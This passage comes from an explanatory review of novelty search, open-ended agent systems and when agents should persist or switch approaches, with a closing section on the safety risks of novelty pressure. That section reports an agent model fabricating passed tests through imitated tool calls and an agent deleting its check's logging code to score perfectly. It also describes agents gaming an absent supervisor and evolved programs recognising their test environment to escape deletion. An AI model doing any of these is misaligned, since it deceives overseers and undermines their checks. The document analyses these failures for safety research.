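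That distance-based method, which is closely related to novelty search, kept rewarding noise in a simpler test. One image was always followed by the same image, and another by an image picked at random from many. The learning-progress bonus dropped to about zero for both within 150 training steps, but the distance-based bonus stayed higher for the random one. An archive alone therefore doesn't stop an agent from being rewarded for noise.

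### Letting a language model judge what is interesting

Rewarding learning progress can also fail, because an agent can steadily get better at something pointless, such as memorising a telephone directory. Packard and colleagues note that open-endedness researchers usually ask for "interesting" novelty, and that the word is vague and subjective.

OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, uses a language model to select interesting tasks. It first uses learning progress to find tasks neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. Given a list of what the agent can already do, the language model then picks the tasks that people would find interestingly different. For instance, if the agent can collect one piece of wood, collecting two is probably not worth much practice.

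OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 successor, removes the fixed list of tasks. A language model proposes a new task and writes the program for it, including the simulated world and the reward. A second model call compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in an archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. The tasks the agent then learns or fails to learn inform the next proposal.

This is probably the most practical way to filter out trivial variation when nobody can write a formula for it. But a model's verdict on what is interesting is hard to check. Park and Choi's model judge accepted harmful website changes because they sounded like good design, and a count of sign-ups exposed its mistakes, but there is no such count for interestingness. A judge may also prefer ideas that resemble its training data, and if it comes from the same model as the agent, it may share the agent's habits.

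A statistical test can sometimes replace the judge. Packard and colleagues describe an analysis of patents in which a new cluster of technology counted as interesting only if a learning algorithm could detect it in the data. Such a test is easier to reproduce than an opinion, but it needs a lot of data and doesn't measure whether the new cluster is useful.

### Exploring Flow-Lenia

In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) used numerical measures to search and left the final judgement to people. Flow-Lenia is a simulated world in which matter flows across a grid without being created or destroyed. Each bit of matter carries its own rules of movement, so different "species" can meet and compete. Small changes to the rules can completely alter the outcome, which makes Flow-Lenia hard to search by hand.

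Michel and colleagues described each simulation by seven numbers. One measured how strongly successful rules spread, and another was the size of a compressed video of the run, as a rough guide to its complexity. The other five measured how evenly the matter was spread at different scales. After an initial batch of random simulations, the search repeated these steps:

1. Choose a random target in the space of seven numbers.
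2. Find the past simulation that came closest to it.
3. Change that simulation's settings slightly and run it.
4. Record the result in the archive, whether or not it hit the target.

The method needs no reward for success, because trying to reach random targets is enough to spread the results out. Michel and colleagues divided each of the seven measures into five ranges and found that the search reached 576 combinations of ranges, compared with 205 for randomly chosen settings. Its results included groups of matter that resembled colonies and large patterns that seemed to feed on smaller ones.

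Random settings are a weak baseline, and the comparison did not include novelty search or MAP-Elites. The search also reached less than 1% of the 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations given by seven measures with five ranges each. Many of the rest may be impossible, but coverage was still growing when the experiment ended.

The video measure has a problem similar to that of the noisy television, because chaotic scenes compress badly and so look complex. The search avoided this by aiming for the whole range of values, not only the highest. Michel and colleagues thought the most interesting worlds were balanced across several measures, without the top score on any of them.

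They then reran 40 varied worlds from the archive at six sizes and for seven lengths of time. Some of the largest runs contained patterns bigger than the original grid. The initial search took little computing time and helped them choose which worlds to rerun, but its grid was too small for these patterns to form.

### A bad description of behaviour

All of these methods depend on how the operator describes behaviour. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls this the most challenging part of novelty search. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. The search treated a robot in a dead end the same as one on the right route if both were equally far from the goal.

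Losing detail did less harm when only neighbouring places were treated as the same. When the maze was divided into 16 squares and only the square where each run ended was recorded, the search still found the goal but took about three times as long.

A bad description of behaviour produces novelty scores that don't match what the agent did. To check for this, the operator can take from the logs some pairs of behaviours that the measure scores as nearly identical and some that it scores as far apart, and compare them by hand. If the distant pairs differ only in wording, or the close pairs had different consequences, the description needs changing. For most jobs, it should record results, such as which products sold at which sites, and leave out the agent's own account of its ideas.

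The description also needs rechecking when the task is scaled up. In Flow-Lenia, some of the coarser measures of how matter was spread became almost identical for every simulation on large grids, so they could no longer be used to distinguish simulations.

### Endless trivial variation

Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the hard maze so that robots could leave it. A robot could then earn a high novelty score by wandering off in a slightly different direction from the previous robot, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search reached the goal in only 5 of 100 runs. Objective-driven search reached it in 2, so rewarding progress toward the goal instead would not have helped.

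In such a run, the outside measure of progress is flat, and few of the new archive entries lead to anything later. The log still looks healthy at first because the archive grows steadily and novelty scores stay high.

As one remedy, Lehman and Stanley suggest a minimum requirement that a behaviour must meet before its novelty counts. A vending agent might earn credit for a new product range only if the range covers its delivery costs. The requirement can also rule out harmful kinds of novelty, though only those the operator has thought of.

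### A space too large to cover

Each extra feature multiplies the number of cells in a MAP-Elites grid. With ten ranges per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. An agent that makes 10,000 attempts can fill at most 1% of the six-feature grid. Nearly every attempt lands in an empty cell and is kept without having to outperform an earlier one, so the search improves very little.

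When a grid has too many cells, only a tiny share of them fill and very few solutions are replaced. The obvious fix is to use fewer features or wider ranges. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up…* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) describes a method in which the operator fixes the number of regions in advance, say 10,000, and a program spreads that many points evenly through the space. Each solution is assigned to its nearest point, however many features there are. Mouret and Clune also describe a version that starts with large cells and divides them later.

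Novelty search itself can work well even with a long description of behavior. Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times during a run, which gave 400 numbers per robot, and saw no significant loss of performance. They think it helped that evolution began with very simple networks, which can't produce many kinds of meaningless wandering.

Michel and colleagues warn that a search that aims for random targets can stall in a space with many dimensions, because the same few past results can be nearest to almost every target. To catch this, the log should record which past result each attempt started from. If a handful account for most attempts, the operator can limit how often each one is used, or choose targets near the edge of what the agent has already reached.

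### Forgetting what the agent already tried

Without an archive, a search for novelty can cycle, much as competing learners do. The population crowds into one region, leaves for an emptier one, and returns once the first region has emptied.

How much the agent needs to store depends on the task. Lehman and Stanley kept only the latest 250 archive entries and still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. But *BR-NS* (2021) notes that novelty search can cycle in higher-dimensional spaces if its archive is too small. MAP-Elites avoids this cycling because a cell's occupant stays until a better design of the same kind replaces it.

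Language-model agents are especially prone to mistaking repeated behaviour for new behaviour, because their scaffolds often shorten or summarise the history. An operator can check for this by keeping a complete record outside the agent's memory and comparing each apparently new behaviour with it. If a behaviour has no close match in the agent's own archive but has one in the full record, the agent has forgotten it. Keeping one example of each kind of attempt, including the failures, usually takes much less space than keeping everything, and prevents more repetition than keeping only the most recent entries.

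## Deciding when an agent should persist and when it should change direction

A complete record shows what an agent has already tried, but not how long it should stay with its current approach. An agent can spend months on a dead end if it never gives up, but if it quits at the first setback, it may never get far enough with any approach to see it work.

### How switching causes loops

Changing direction doesn't always get an agent out of a loop. The agent that alternated between European and US date formats changed its approach after every error, and each change undid the one before. Telling it to try something different after a failure would have kept it looping.

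Suppose a robot moves around a grid by always stepping to the neighbouring cell that looks most promising. From cell A, it can go to B (score 5) or C (4.8), so it goes to B. From B, it can go to A (5) or D (4.9), so it goes back to A. It will move between these two cells forever, even though C and D look almost as good.

With a 0.5 penalty on any move that undoes the last one, going back from B to A scores only 4.5, so the robot moves on to D and the loop ends.

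A penalty of 0.05 would be too small, because A would still score 4.95 and the robot would go back. A very large penalty is dangerous. If D were a hazard with a score of 1, a penalty of 5 would drive the robot into it, while a penalty of 0.5 would let the robot retreat to A and then try C. The rule also can't break longer loops, because a robot that circles a block of cells never undoes its last move.

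An operator can do something similar with a language-model agent by requiring new evidence before it returns to a plan it has just dropped.

### Three responses to a plateau

Three systems change how they search when progress stalls. All three have language models write programs, score the programs automatically, and use the results to write better ones. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves most decisions to the agents but interrupts them when they get stuck. *ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks which ideas seem to raise scores and temporarily discourages their use. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEvo, in which a second agent rewrites the search procedure.

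| System | Trigger | Response | Main tests | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORAL | Five evaluations in a row without beating the agent's own best | Tells the agent to try a fundamentally different approach | 11 maths and computer-systems tasks | Best or joint-best of four methods on all 11 |
| ExpEvolve | About 40 programs in a row without a better score | Explores more at random and reverses some learned preferences | 11 maths tasks, with 200 programs per run | Average equal to or better than the simpler method it builds on, on all 11 |
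| AEvo | The second agent's judgement, with no fixed threshold | Edits the selection rules, prompts, tools or goals | Two agent and reasoning benchmarks | 26% relative gain over the best rival, at about three times the cost |

CORAL's message asks the agent to work out why its scores have levelled off and to study the best attempts, especially other agents'. The agent then goes back to the best program and builds something different from it. It should give the new approach two or three evaluations before judging it. If the agent still hasn't improved after five more evaluations, it gets the message again.

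In a harder test, CORAL's agents had to speed up a program for a simulated processor. The previous best version took 1,363 clock cycles. One agent reduced this to 1,350 in 56 evaluations, and four agents that shared their notes and programs reached 1,103 in 596. A single agent without notes and reusable skills reached only 1,601. Qu and colleagues did not test CORAL without the message to change direction, so the message's contribution is unknown.

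Five evaluations may also be too few. In the four-agent run, only 9% of evaluations beat the team's best. If each evaluation had an independent 9% chance of success, five in a row would fail 0.91⁵ ≈ 62% of the time, even in a healthy search. The same calculation gives 6% for the single agent, which improved in 43% of its evaluations. CORAL compares each agent with its own best, which may rise more often than the team's, so 62% is probably too high. Even so, one threshold is unlikely to suit both runs.

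When its best score stops improving, ExpEvolve re-examines the ideas it has learned to prefer. A language model reads the eight best programs and lists features they share, and a second judges which of the preferred ideas depend on those features. Instead of adding these ideas to new programs, the system now removes them. It also explores more at random. In the version that writes ten programs at a time, the average number written without a preferred idea rises from six to between nine and ten, then drops to about seven. These changes end as soon as the best score improves.

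Chen and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this reversal. Suppose every program tried so far has either both idea A and idea B or neither, so the scores would be the same whether A or B was responsible. If the best program is different in the two cases, and every other choice has a loss of at least Δ, the search can't pick the right program more than half the time in both. Its expected loss is therefore at least Δ/2 in one of them, however many programs of these two kinds it tests. To tell the cases apart, it has to try one idea without the other.

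ExpEvolve's largest gain was on a task about building a matrix, where the average score rose from 0.66 to 0.92 when the system wrote ten programs at a time. On several other tasks, it only matched the simpler method in at least one setting. The 200-program budget doesn't count the extra model calls ExpEvolve makes to identify and judge ideas. The gains come from the whole system, which uses its list of ideas throughout the run.

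AEvo's second agent reviews the record after each stretch of work and decides what to change and how long the next stretch should be. On a set of visual puzzles, it first had the system try several solutions at once, then fixed a fault in how the system read feedback. When the search got stuck again, it discarded old feedback and asked for more varied solutions, which produced a better result. Its next two revisions pushed the search even further from earlier attempts, and results got worse.

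On the same processor task, AEvo got down to 1,138 cycles in 100 rounds using GPT-5.4. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the same model without AEvo, got down to 1,667. When Zhang and colleagues tested AEvo without the second agent's written instructions, the best of three runs got down to only 1,407 cycles, and one run ended after 37 rounds. Coding agents often stopped early once improvements became hard to find, which suggests that AEvo helped partly by keeping the agent working.

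### Restarting from an older branch

CORAL sends a stuck agent back to the best program so far, but that program may be a dead end. An archive lets the search restart from an earlier version instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025 that rewrites its own code, works this way. It tests each new version on programming problems and archives the versions that can still edit code. When it picks a version to modify next, it favours high scores and few existing descendants, but gives every archived version some chance. Its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Its developers also tested a variant without the archive, which could modify only its latest version, and this improved far less. A bad rewrite does more damage in that variant, because the weakened agent has to write the next version. (At least one archived agent cheated on a test,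 so an operator should recheck an old version's score before restarting from it.)

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 successor, chooses branches differently. Its developers found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how well its descendants would do, so they judged each branch by its descendants' results. HyperAgents, from 2026, can also rewrite the procedure that produces its improvements. It too did worse when its developers removed the archive.

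CORAL's results also suggest that having several branches to choose from helps. In the four-agent run on the processor task, 36% of attempts started from another agent's program. These attempts beat the team's best 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and produced two-thirds of the new records. Agents probably chose good programs to copy, so some of the difference may come from better starting points.

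But an archive doesn't guarantee progress. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the processor task, HyperAgents with GPT-5.4 reached only 3,015 cycles, far behind Codex without an archive.

### Station: making agents stick to a question

These systems can use a score to check quickly whether a change helped, but much research has no such score. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) reports on Station, a simulated research community in which agents choose their own questions.

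Station has six agents at a time, running on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They run experiments, publish papers in a shared archive and send each other messages. A run lasts 300 ticks, and each agent takes one turn per tick. An agent leaves after 150 ticks at most, and its successor can inherit its notes.

Without a score, agents tended to drift towards questions that were easy to investigate and then argue that these were important. In their instructions, Du and Chung warn of several such "attractor tasks". Some agents tried to prove that a method nobody believed in would not work. Others built one diagnostic tool after another, or made small changes to the best existing method. This work is easy to mistake for progress because it produces a steady flow of experiments and papers.

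Du and Chung added two mechanisms to counter this. The first is a Supervisor, an agent that may not run experiments or publish. Each of the other agents sends the Supervisor a proposal explaining why a human researcher would care about its research question, and commits to that question for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor checks in regularly and rejects almost every request to change direction early, even after negative results. It makes an exception only if the work is impossible, for example because an essential software package is missing. After 60 ticks, the agent can renew its commitment or propose something else.

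The second mechanism is a review every 50 ticks, in which GPT-5.5 takes the agent's place for three turns and assesses its work as an outside expert would. The questions vary between reviews. In one review, GPT-5.5 considers whether the agent drops ideas after a few failed experiments and whether it is stuck on a futile method. Reviews can therefore encourage an agent either to persist or to change direction.

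In one case, an agent was assigned to study how a game-playing program plans, but it had been studying how the program keeps track of fixed walls, which had little to do with planning. After a review, the agent applied the same analysis to movable boxes instead.

### What Station rediscovered

Du and Chung gave Station the research questions from three recent conference papers, without the papers' findings or web access, and ran each task three times. They divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items and counted an item only if Station's final report stated it and gave evidence for it. An automated grader scored the reports, and its judgements matched those of an author of one of the papers in 64 of 66 sampled cases.

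| Task | Station | Codex with several agents | AI Scientist-v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How a game-playing program plans | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Simple structure in language-model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How a network with memory represents time | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The ranges for AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system, cover versions running on three models. All the systems had about as much time for experiments as Station, or more.

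When Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and the reviews, Station's score on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The drop was especially large for findings that required an agent to locate a plan inside the program and alter it to change the program's behaviour. Without the two mechanisms, agents often kept looking for more internal signals instead of building on those they had found.

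The average project shortened from 67.0 to 55.5 ticks, although this is partly automatic because the Supervisor forbids most early changes. The agent deepened or checked its existing work after 71.7% of the reviews, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how often agents would have done so without a review.

The comparison used one task, with three runs per version. It removed both mechanisms together, so it can't separate the effect of commitment from that of review. Station scored far higher than its rivals on this task even without either mechanism, so most of its lead must have another cause, such as its mix of models or the way agents share results. The models may have seen the planning paper in training, since it came out before some of their knowledge cutoffs. Chung also co-wrote that paper, though he and Du fixed the list of findings before the runs.

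Station improved little after tick 100, when it had recovered 61.2% of the findings on average, 1.5 points below its final score. Agents work alone for the first 20 ticks, so the first 100 ticks have room for about one full 60-tick commitment. The evidence therefore supports staying with a question for one commitment period more strongly than it supports persisting for the whole run.

The agents also continued to choose poor questions. An author of the planning paper rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 out of 5.

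Two further tasks had no hidden paper to rediscover. In one, a language model picks up a preference, such as liking cats, by training on number sequences produced by another model with that preference. The agents found that the preference transferred best at a medium value of one training setting, and that when transfer failed at a high value, training only the model's early layers could make it succeed. Du and Chung confirmed the second result for five animals. In later work, the first result disappeared when researchers tuned the learning rate and used enough data, so a finding can seem well supported and still depend on a particular setup.

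### Why CORAL favours change and Station favours commitment

CORAL tells an agent to change direction after five evaluations without improvement, whereas Station's Supervisor usually forbids a change for 60 ticks. The most likely explanation is the kind of feedback each task gives. On the processor task, every program gets a cycle count, so an agent can try a new approach, see within minutes that it is worse, and go back to the best program, losing only time.

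Station's agents have no such number. A failed experiment might mean that the question is a dead end or that the answer needs another month of work, and agents can always expect quicker results from an easier question. Changing direction is also more disruptive because later findings build on earlier ones. An agent has to find where a program stores its plan before it can change that plan.

Station's weakest result fits this explanation. On the task about memory networks, agents often worked on increasing how much the networks remembered, which they could measure, and neglected the harder question of how the networks represent time.

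The two systems are less opposed than their rules suggest. CORAL's agents return to their best work and keep what they have learned, while Station's reviews can push an agent to drop a futile method. Neither experiment tested its rule alone, and nobody has tried Station's 60-tick commitment on CORAL's tasks or CORAL's rule on Station's tasks. For now, it seems reasonable to allow quick changes when feedback is fast and reliable, and to require longer commitments when it is slow or a matter of opinion.

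### What to do about a flat curve

Once the outside measure has stayed flat for longer than it does in healthy runs, the operator can work through these steps:

1. Check the measure. Rerun the best result and confirm that it is valid. Qu and colleagues found that one of their borrowed evaluators gave positive scores to invalid schedules, and another skipped test cases on which a program failed. Faults like these can give a bad program an early record that no honest one can beat, and the curve then stays flat however well the agent works.
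2. Look for a ceiling. One CORAL agent had a program that took 1,181 cycles and calculated that one part of the processor needed at least 1,158 of them. Rearranging the same operations could therefore save at most 23 cycles. Moving work to another part of the processor lowered that limit, and CORAL eventually reached 1,103. If the limit belongs to the approach, the agent needs a new approach. If it belongs to the task, the agent has finished.
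3. Continue if the flat stretch could easily be chance. If a share p of attempts normally succeed, n failures in a row have a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this below 5%, the operator should wait for 6 failures when p is 43%, but 32 when p is 9%. Successes usually become rarer as results improve, so p should come from recent healthy work. If there is no score, agree on a fixed period in advance and have a different model review the work at the end of it.
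4. Branch if the flat stretch is too long for chance. Let the current line continue on part of the budget, and start another from an older version that took a different approach. Give the new branch enough attempts to have a fair chance. If only 9% of attempts usually succeed, two or three failures say almost nothing about it.
5. Reset if fresh branches do better than the current line, or if the agent keeps returning to the same failed plan. Clear its working context and restart it from a tested version, but keep the archive and a short list of what failed and under what conditions. Without that list, the agent may repeat the same mistakes.
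6. Stop when varied branches have also stalled and another gain would cost more than it is worth. Zhang and colleagues ended a run after 25 rounds without improvement. On their hardest tasks, Qu and colleagues stopped after 100 evaluations or two hours without improvement, whichever came first. Save the best version and the full record, so that a better model or a new tool can pick up the work later.

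## Safety risks of pressure toward novelty

Branching, resetting, asking for more varied solutions and rewarding novelty can all get a stuck agent moving again, but they also lead it to do things nobody has seen it do before. Some researchers regard this as a safety problem in its own right.

### Creativity against control

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argued that creativity and control are in tension, mainly because the designer of an open-ended system influences its products only indirectly.

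They separate what the designer wants (the ideal objective, which includes doing no harm) from what the algorithm rewards (the explicit incentives) and what the resulting agents pursue (the agent incentives). In ordinary training, the designer can usually reward the goal directly, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the designer has to guess what to reward so that the search might eventually produce something useful. For example, someone who wants intelligent agents might reward survival in a simulated world and hope that intelligence follows.

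Biological evolution illustrates both gaps. It produced human intelligence, although it selects for survival and reproduction, not directly for intelligence. Humans also don't simply maximise their number of descendants; many use birth control, for example.

Ecoffet and colleagues think the second gap is partly a good thing, because much of what people value comes from having outgrown evolution's incentives. In a standard AI safety thought experiment, a superintelligent machine turns everything it can reach into paperclips because that is its goal. An agent that could question its goal might not do this. But most safety research tries to align an AI's goals closely with human ones, and an agent that can outgrow its goals could presumably outgrow good ones too.

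They also compare two societies that are trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, while in the other, a central agency decides what they study and whom they tell. The first society might publish instructions for a weapon, and the second would probably make slow progress. Nobody knows how to design a system that gets most of the benefit with little of the risk.

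The paper's evidence is mostly analogies, which support conflicting conclusions. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has made. But the cane toads that people released in Australia did great ecological damage and didn't solve the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that existing experiments don't settle the matter and offer few confident recommendations.

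### The position papers of 2025 and 2026

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, tried to derive the danger from Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Under that definition, if an observer stops watching a system, its later outputs will keep getting harder for that observer to predict. An operator who approves the system today therefore can't foresee its later outputs well enough to judge whether they will be safe.

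The last step follows from unpredictability only if the system can produce harmful outputs and nothing is in place to stop them. That depends on the system's tools and permissions. A system that could only write melodies, for example, might surprise its listeners forever without hurting anyone.

Sheth and colleagues add that ordinary reinforcement learning is easier to predict, because the agent tends towards whatever earns a high reward. This is true to an extent, but researchers who evolved simulated creatures knew exactly what they were rewarding and were still surprised by the results.

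Two of their other arguments apply more directly to a long-running agent. Safety tests go out of date when the agent keeps changing, and agents that are harmless alone may do harm together. (Claude's agents committed crimes in Emergence World's mixed town but not in their own, although no novelty reward was involved.)

They also claim that a system can have only two of safety, speed and novelty, which they call an "impossible triangle". Suppose an agent produces 50 new plans a day and its operator can check 10. The agent can slow down, reuse plans that the operator has already checked, or carry out the 40 unchecked ones. The constraint is real, but "impossible" is too strong because better tools would let the operator check more plans.

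Sheth and colleagues list some objections to their own position. One is that current systems are too weak to do much harm, so safety work can wait. Another is that open-ended systems are uncontrollable, so safety work is futile. The second seems to me more a reason not to run such a system than an objection.

 As for the first, waiting for a system to do harm means learning about the danger from the damage.

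In July 2026, the same five researchers presented *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, which classifies the risks and calls for work on them before anyone deploys such agents widely. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, ELLIS Institute Tübingen's summary of the paper, highlights the risk that small errors will compound, but also acknowledges that overly tight constraints could limit the creativity that makes these systems worth building.

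The 2020 and 2025 papers suggest several ways novelty pressure might cause harm. They contain no experiments, but their suggestions can be checked against other researchers' results.

### Behaviour that nobody thought to check

Evaluators can test only for behaviour they have imagined. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of evolved programs that surprised their makers. Two involve MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution of each kind.

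In one case, researchers wanted to give a six-legged robot a stock of gaits to use if a leg broke. They used MAP-Elites to search for the fastest gait for every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground throughout, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

In the other, a robot arm had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open, which let the arm hold and carry the box. This should worry an operator more than the elbow-walking, because operators often limit an agent by taking away a tool.

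This kind of surprise can also occur without novelty pressure. In a 1996 experiment with a fixed goal, researchers rewarded a simulated arm for reaching a target, unaware that a fault had disabled its main motor. The arm slowly turned its elbow away from the target and whipped it back, which swung the whole robot round. Novelty pressure probably makes such surprises more frequent, since a search for speed alone would not have rewarded a gait for never using the feet.

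### Gaps in simulators and tests

Most of the cheating in Lehman and colleagues' collection came from searches that rewarded a conventional score:

| What the search rewarded | What it produced |
| --- | --- |
| A creature's average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them turning somersaults |
| Stopping a landing aircraft with little mechanical stress | A braking force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded zero |
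| Passing tests for a sorting program | A program that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted |
| Matching target outputs stored in files | A program that deleted the files, which gave it and its rivals perfect scores |
| Winning at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | A first move so far away that opponents' programs ran out of memory |
| Points in the video game Q*bert | A sequence of moves that set off a bug and raised the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million |

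None of these searches needed a novelty reward to find an exploit. Each score left out something its designer took for granted, and exploiting that omission was easier than doing the intended task.

The case most relevant to safety testing had no designed score. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, the system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while, then began to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. When Ofria varied the inputs, the programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some escaped deletion. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking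 copying speeds along each line of descent during the run itself. Ordinary selection for reproduction, combined with the deletion of faster copiers, explains the programs' behaviour.

These stories can't show how often each kind of search exploits a simulator, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising. Searches with a conventional score are also the most common kind in practical work, which may partly explain why they dominate the table.

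Novelty rewards may also encourage the exploitation of simulator bugs. A creature that a physics bug throws into the air may land where no other creature has been, and it would receive a high novelty score for that. The score would fall as more creatures did the same, but the search might then move on to another bug.

The novelty measure itself can have gaps too, as with the noisy television. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that can carry out an informative inspection or keep a random display running. Each observation has one of four labels, 0 to 3, and earns a bonus of

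1/√(N + 1)

where N is the number of times the agent has already seen that label. Suppose the agent makes 100 observations. If the display shows all four labels equally often, the bonuses add up to about 35. With inspection, at most two observations can be anything other than 0, so the total is at most about 20. The agent does better by watching the display, even though it learns nothing about the world. This is reward exploitation of the usual kind, with novelty as the flawed objective.

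### The Darwin Gödel Machine's false results

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe two separate incidents in their self-rewriting coding agent. In the first, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced a false report that it had run a project's tests and that all six had passed. It had run nothing, and had written an imitation of the tool call and its results as plain text. Zhang and colleagues found that the model tended to do this when its context grew very long. This fault in the model can be explained without a novelty reward or selection for high scores.

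The researchers then asked the machine to fix the fault. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever it actually used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant that the model had imitated a tool call. An agent's score, averaged over three programming tasks, could reach 1 for avoiding such imitations and 2 if it also used tools in every call.

Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Agents in its lineage had tried several real remedies, such as deleting imitated tool calls from the output. Another agent reached a perfect 2 after two rewrites. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check found nothing even though the model could still invent results.

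Pressure for a high score explains this second incident well, because any search that kept the top scorer would have kept this agent. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format", so it may not have been an attempt to cheat. Selection favours a change that falsely raises the score, regardless of intent.

Novelty pressure may have contributed to the cheating. The machine is more likely to select parents with high scores and few descendants, so it explores branches that a simpler search would drop. But Zhang and colleagues compared the versions with and without an archive only on coding performance, so their results don't show whether the archive made cheating more common. They found that agents gamed the check more often when they could see its code, which suggests that the check's design contributed. The archive also helps safety by keeping a record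 of every rewrite for people to review.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The case against rewarding novelty is much stronger when a single bad action can do permanent damage. A novelty bonus shrinks only after the agent has tried something, and by then it may have broken a robot or sent an email. If 20 irreversible actions are available, an agent that seeks reward will try those that look likely to earn it, whereas one that seeks only novelty has a reason to try all 20.

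*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes a method by which real robots learn a varied set of skills. Because some skills, such as falling, can damage the robot, the method adds a safety constraint to the search for variety. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of a cooking robot that learns to harm people with a kitchen knife.

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, tested the idea in simulation. Their starting point was a method that rewards an agent for learning skills that take it far across its environment in different directions. The method treats hazardous and safe areas alike. They added a second reward, learned from comparisons between pairs of behaviours:

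total reward = α × preference reward + diversity reward

A higher α generally gives better-behaved but less varied skills. In a simple room with hazards, the agent trained with the combined reward avoided the dangerous areas and still covered the safe ones well. With a different method, which first maximised the true reward and then looked for variety, the agent also behaved well but covered less of the room.

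This is good evidence that a reward for variety alone does not discourage dangerous behaviour, and that some of the danger can be avoided without giving up much variety. But most of the preferences came from a program that knew the true reward, and real people would be less consistent. Hussonnois and colleagues also set α to zero at the start of training, because early behaviour is too limited for comparisons to be informative. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would be learning from the diversity reward alone before anyone had taught it what to avoid.

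Ordinary optimisation can also do permanent damage, as with the program that deleted its target files. A novelty reward can make a destructive action attractive simply because the agent has never done it, whereas a conventional reward does so only if the action appears to increase that reward.

### Small changes that add up

If each rewrite of an agent had an independent 1% chance of breaking a safeguard, the safeguard would survive 80 rewrites only about 45% of the time (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). A safety test run before the first rewrite would then be a poor guide to the last version's safety, even though each change looked minor.

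*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied agents that improve themselves and found that models became less safe after training on data they had generated, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. Changes to the workflow, such as an apparently harmless step that combined several answers into one, could also raise the rate of unsafe behaviour. Adding an instruction to pay attention to safety lowered it again.

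These experiments did not test novelty pressure. The suspected cause of the memory problems was that agents relied too heavily on past experience without questioning it, which is nearly the opposite of seeking novelty. An agent that repeats what worked before can therefore also drift from the behavior its safety tests covered. Novelty pressure would plausibly speed up this drift by making the agent change more often, though this is an inference. Operators could account for it by scheduling new tests after a set number of changes instead of a set number of days.

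### The same agent with and without novelty pressure

No published experiment appears to have compared the same agent with and without a novelty reward on a direct measure of safety. The closest experiment, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), used other methods to encourage agents to explore.

Çağatan and Zhao adapted a set of small grid puzzles for language models. The agent learns from an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures whether it did what the designers wanted. In the puzzle Absent Supervisor, the short route crosses a tile that the agent should avoid, but the observed reward penalises this only when a supervisor is present. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter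 model, the observed reward was about 25 and the hidden reward about 10. The untrained models had no such gap.

| Change to training | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move | More exploration at first, then the same unsafe route |
| Small bonus for varied output (weight 0.01) | The same exploits as without the bonus |
| Larger bonus (weight 0.1) | Incoherent output and very low rewards |

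Encouraging exploration therefore did not change how safe the final behaviour was, until the bonus was large enough to break the agent. However, the bonus rewarded varied wording rather than new behaviour. The unsafe route in this puzzle was also the obvious one, so exploration could have made the agent safer but was unlikely to make it less safe. A fair test of the hazard would also need puzzles in which the unsafe action is the unfamiliar one.

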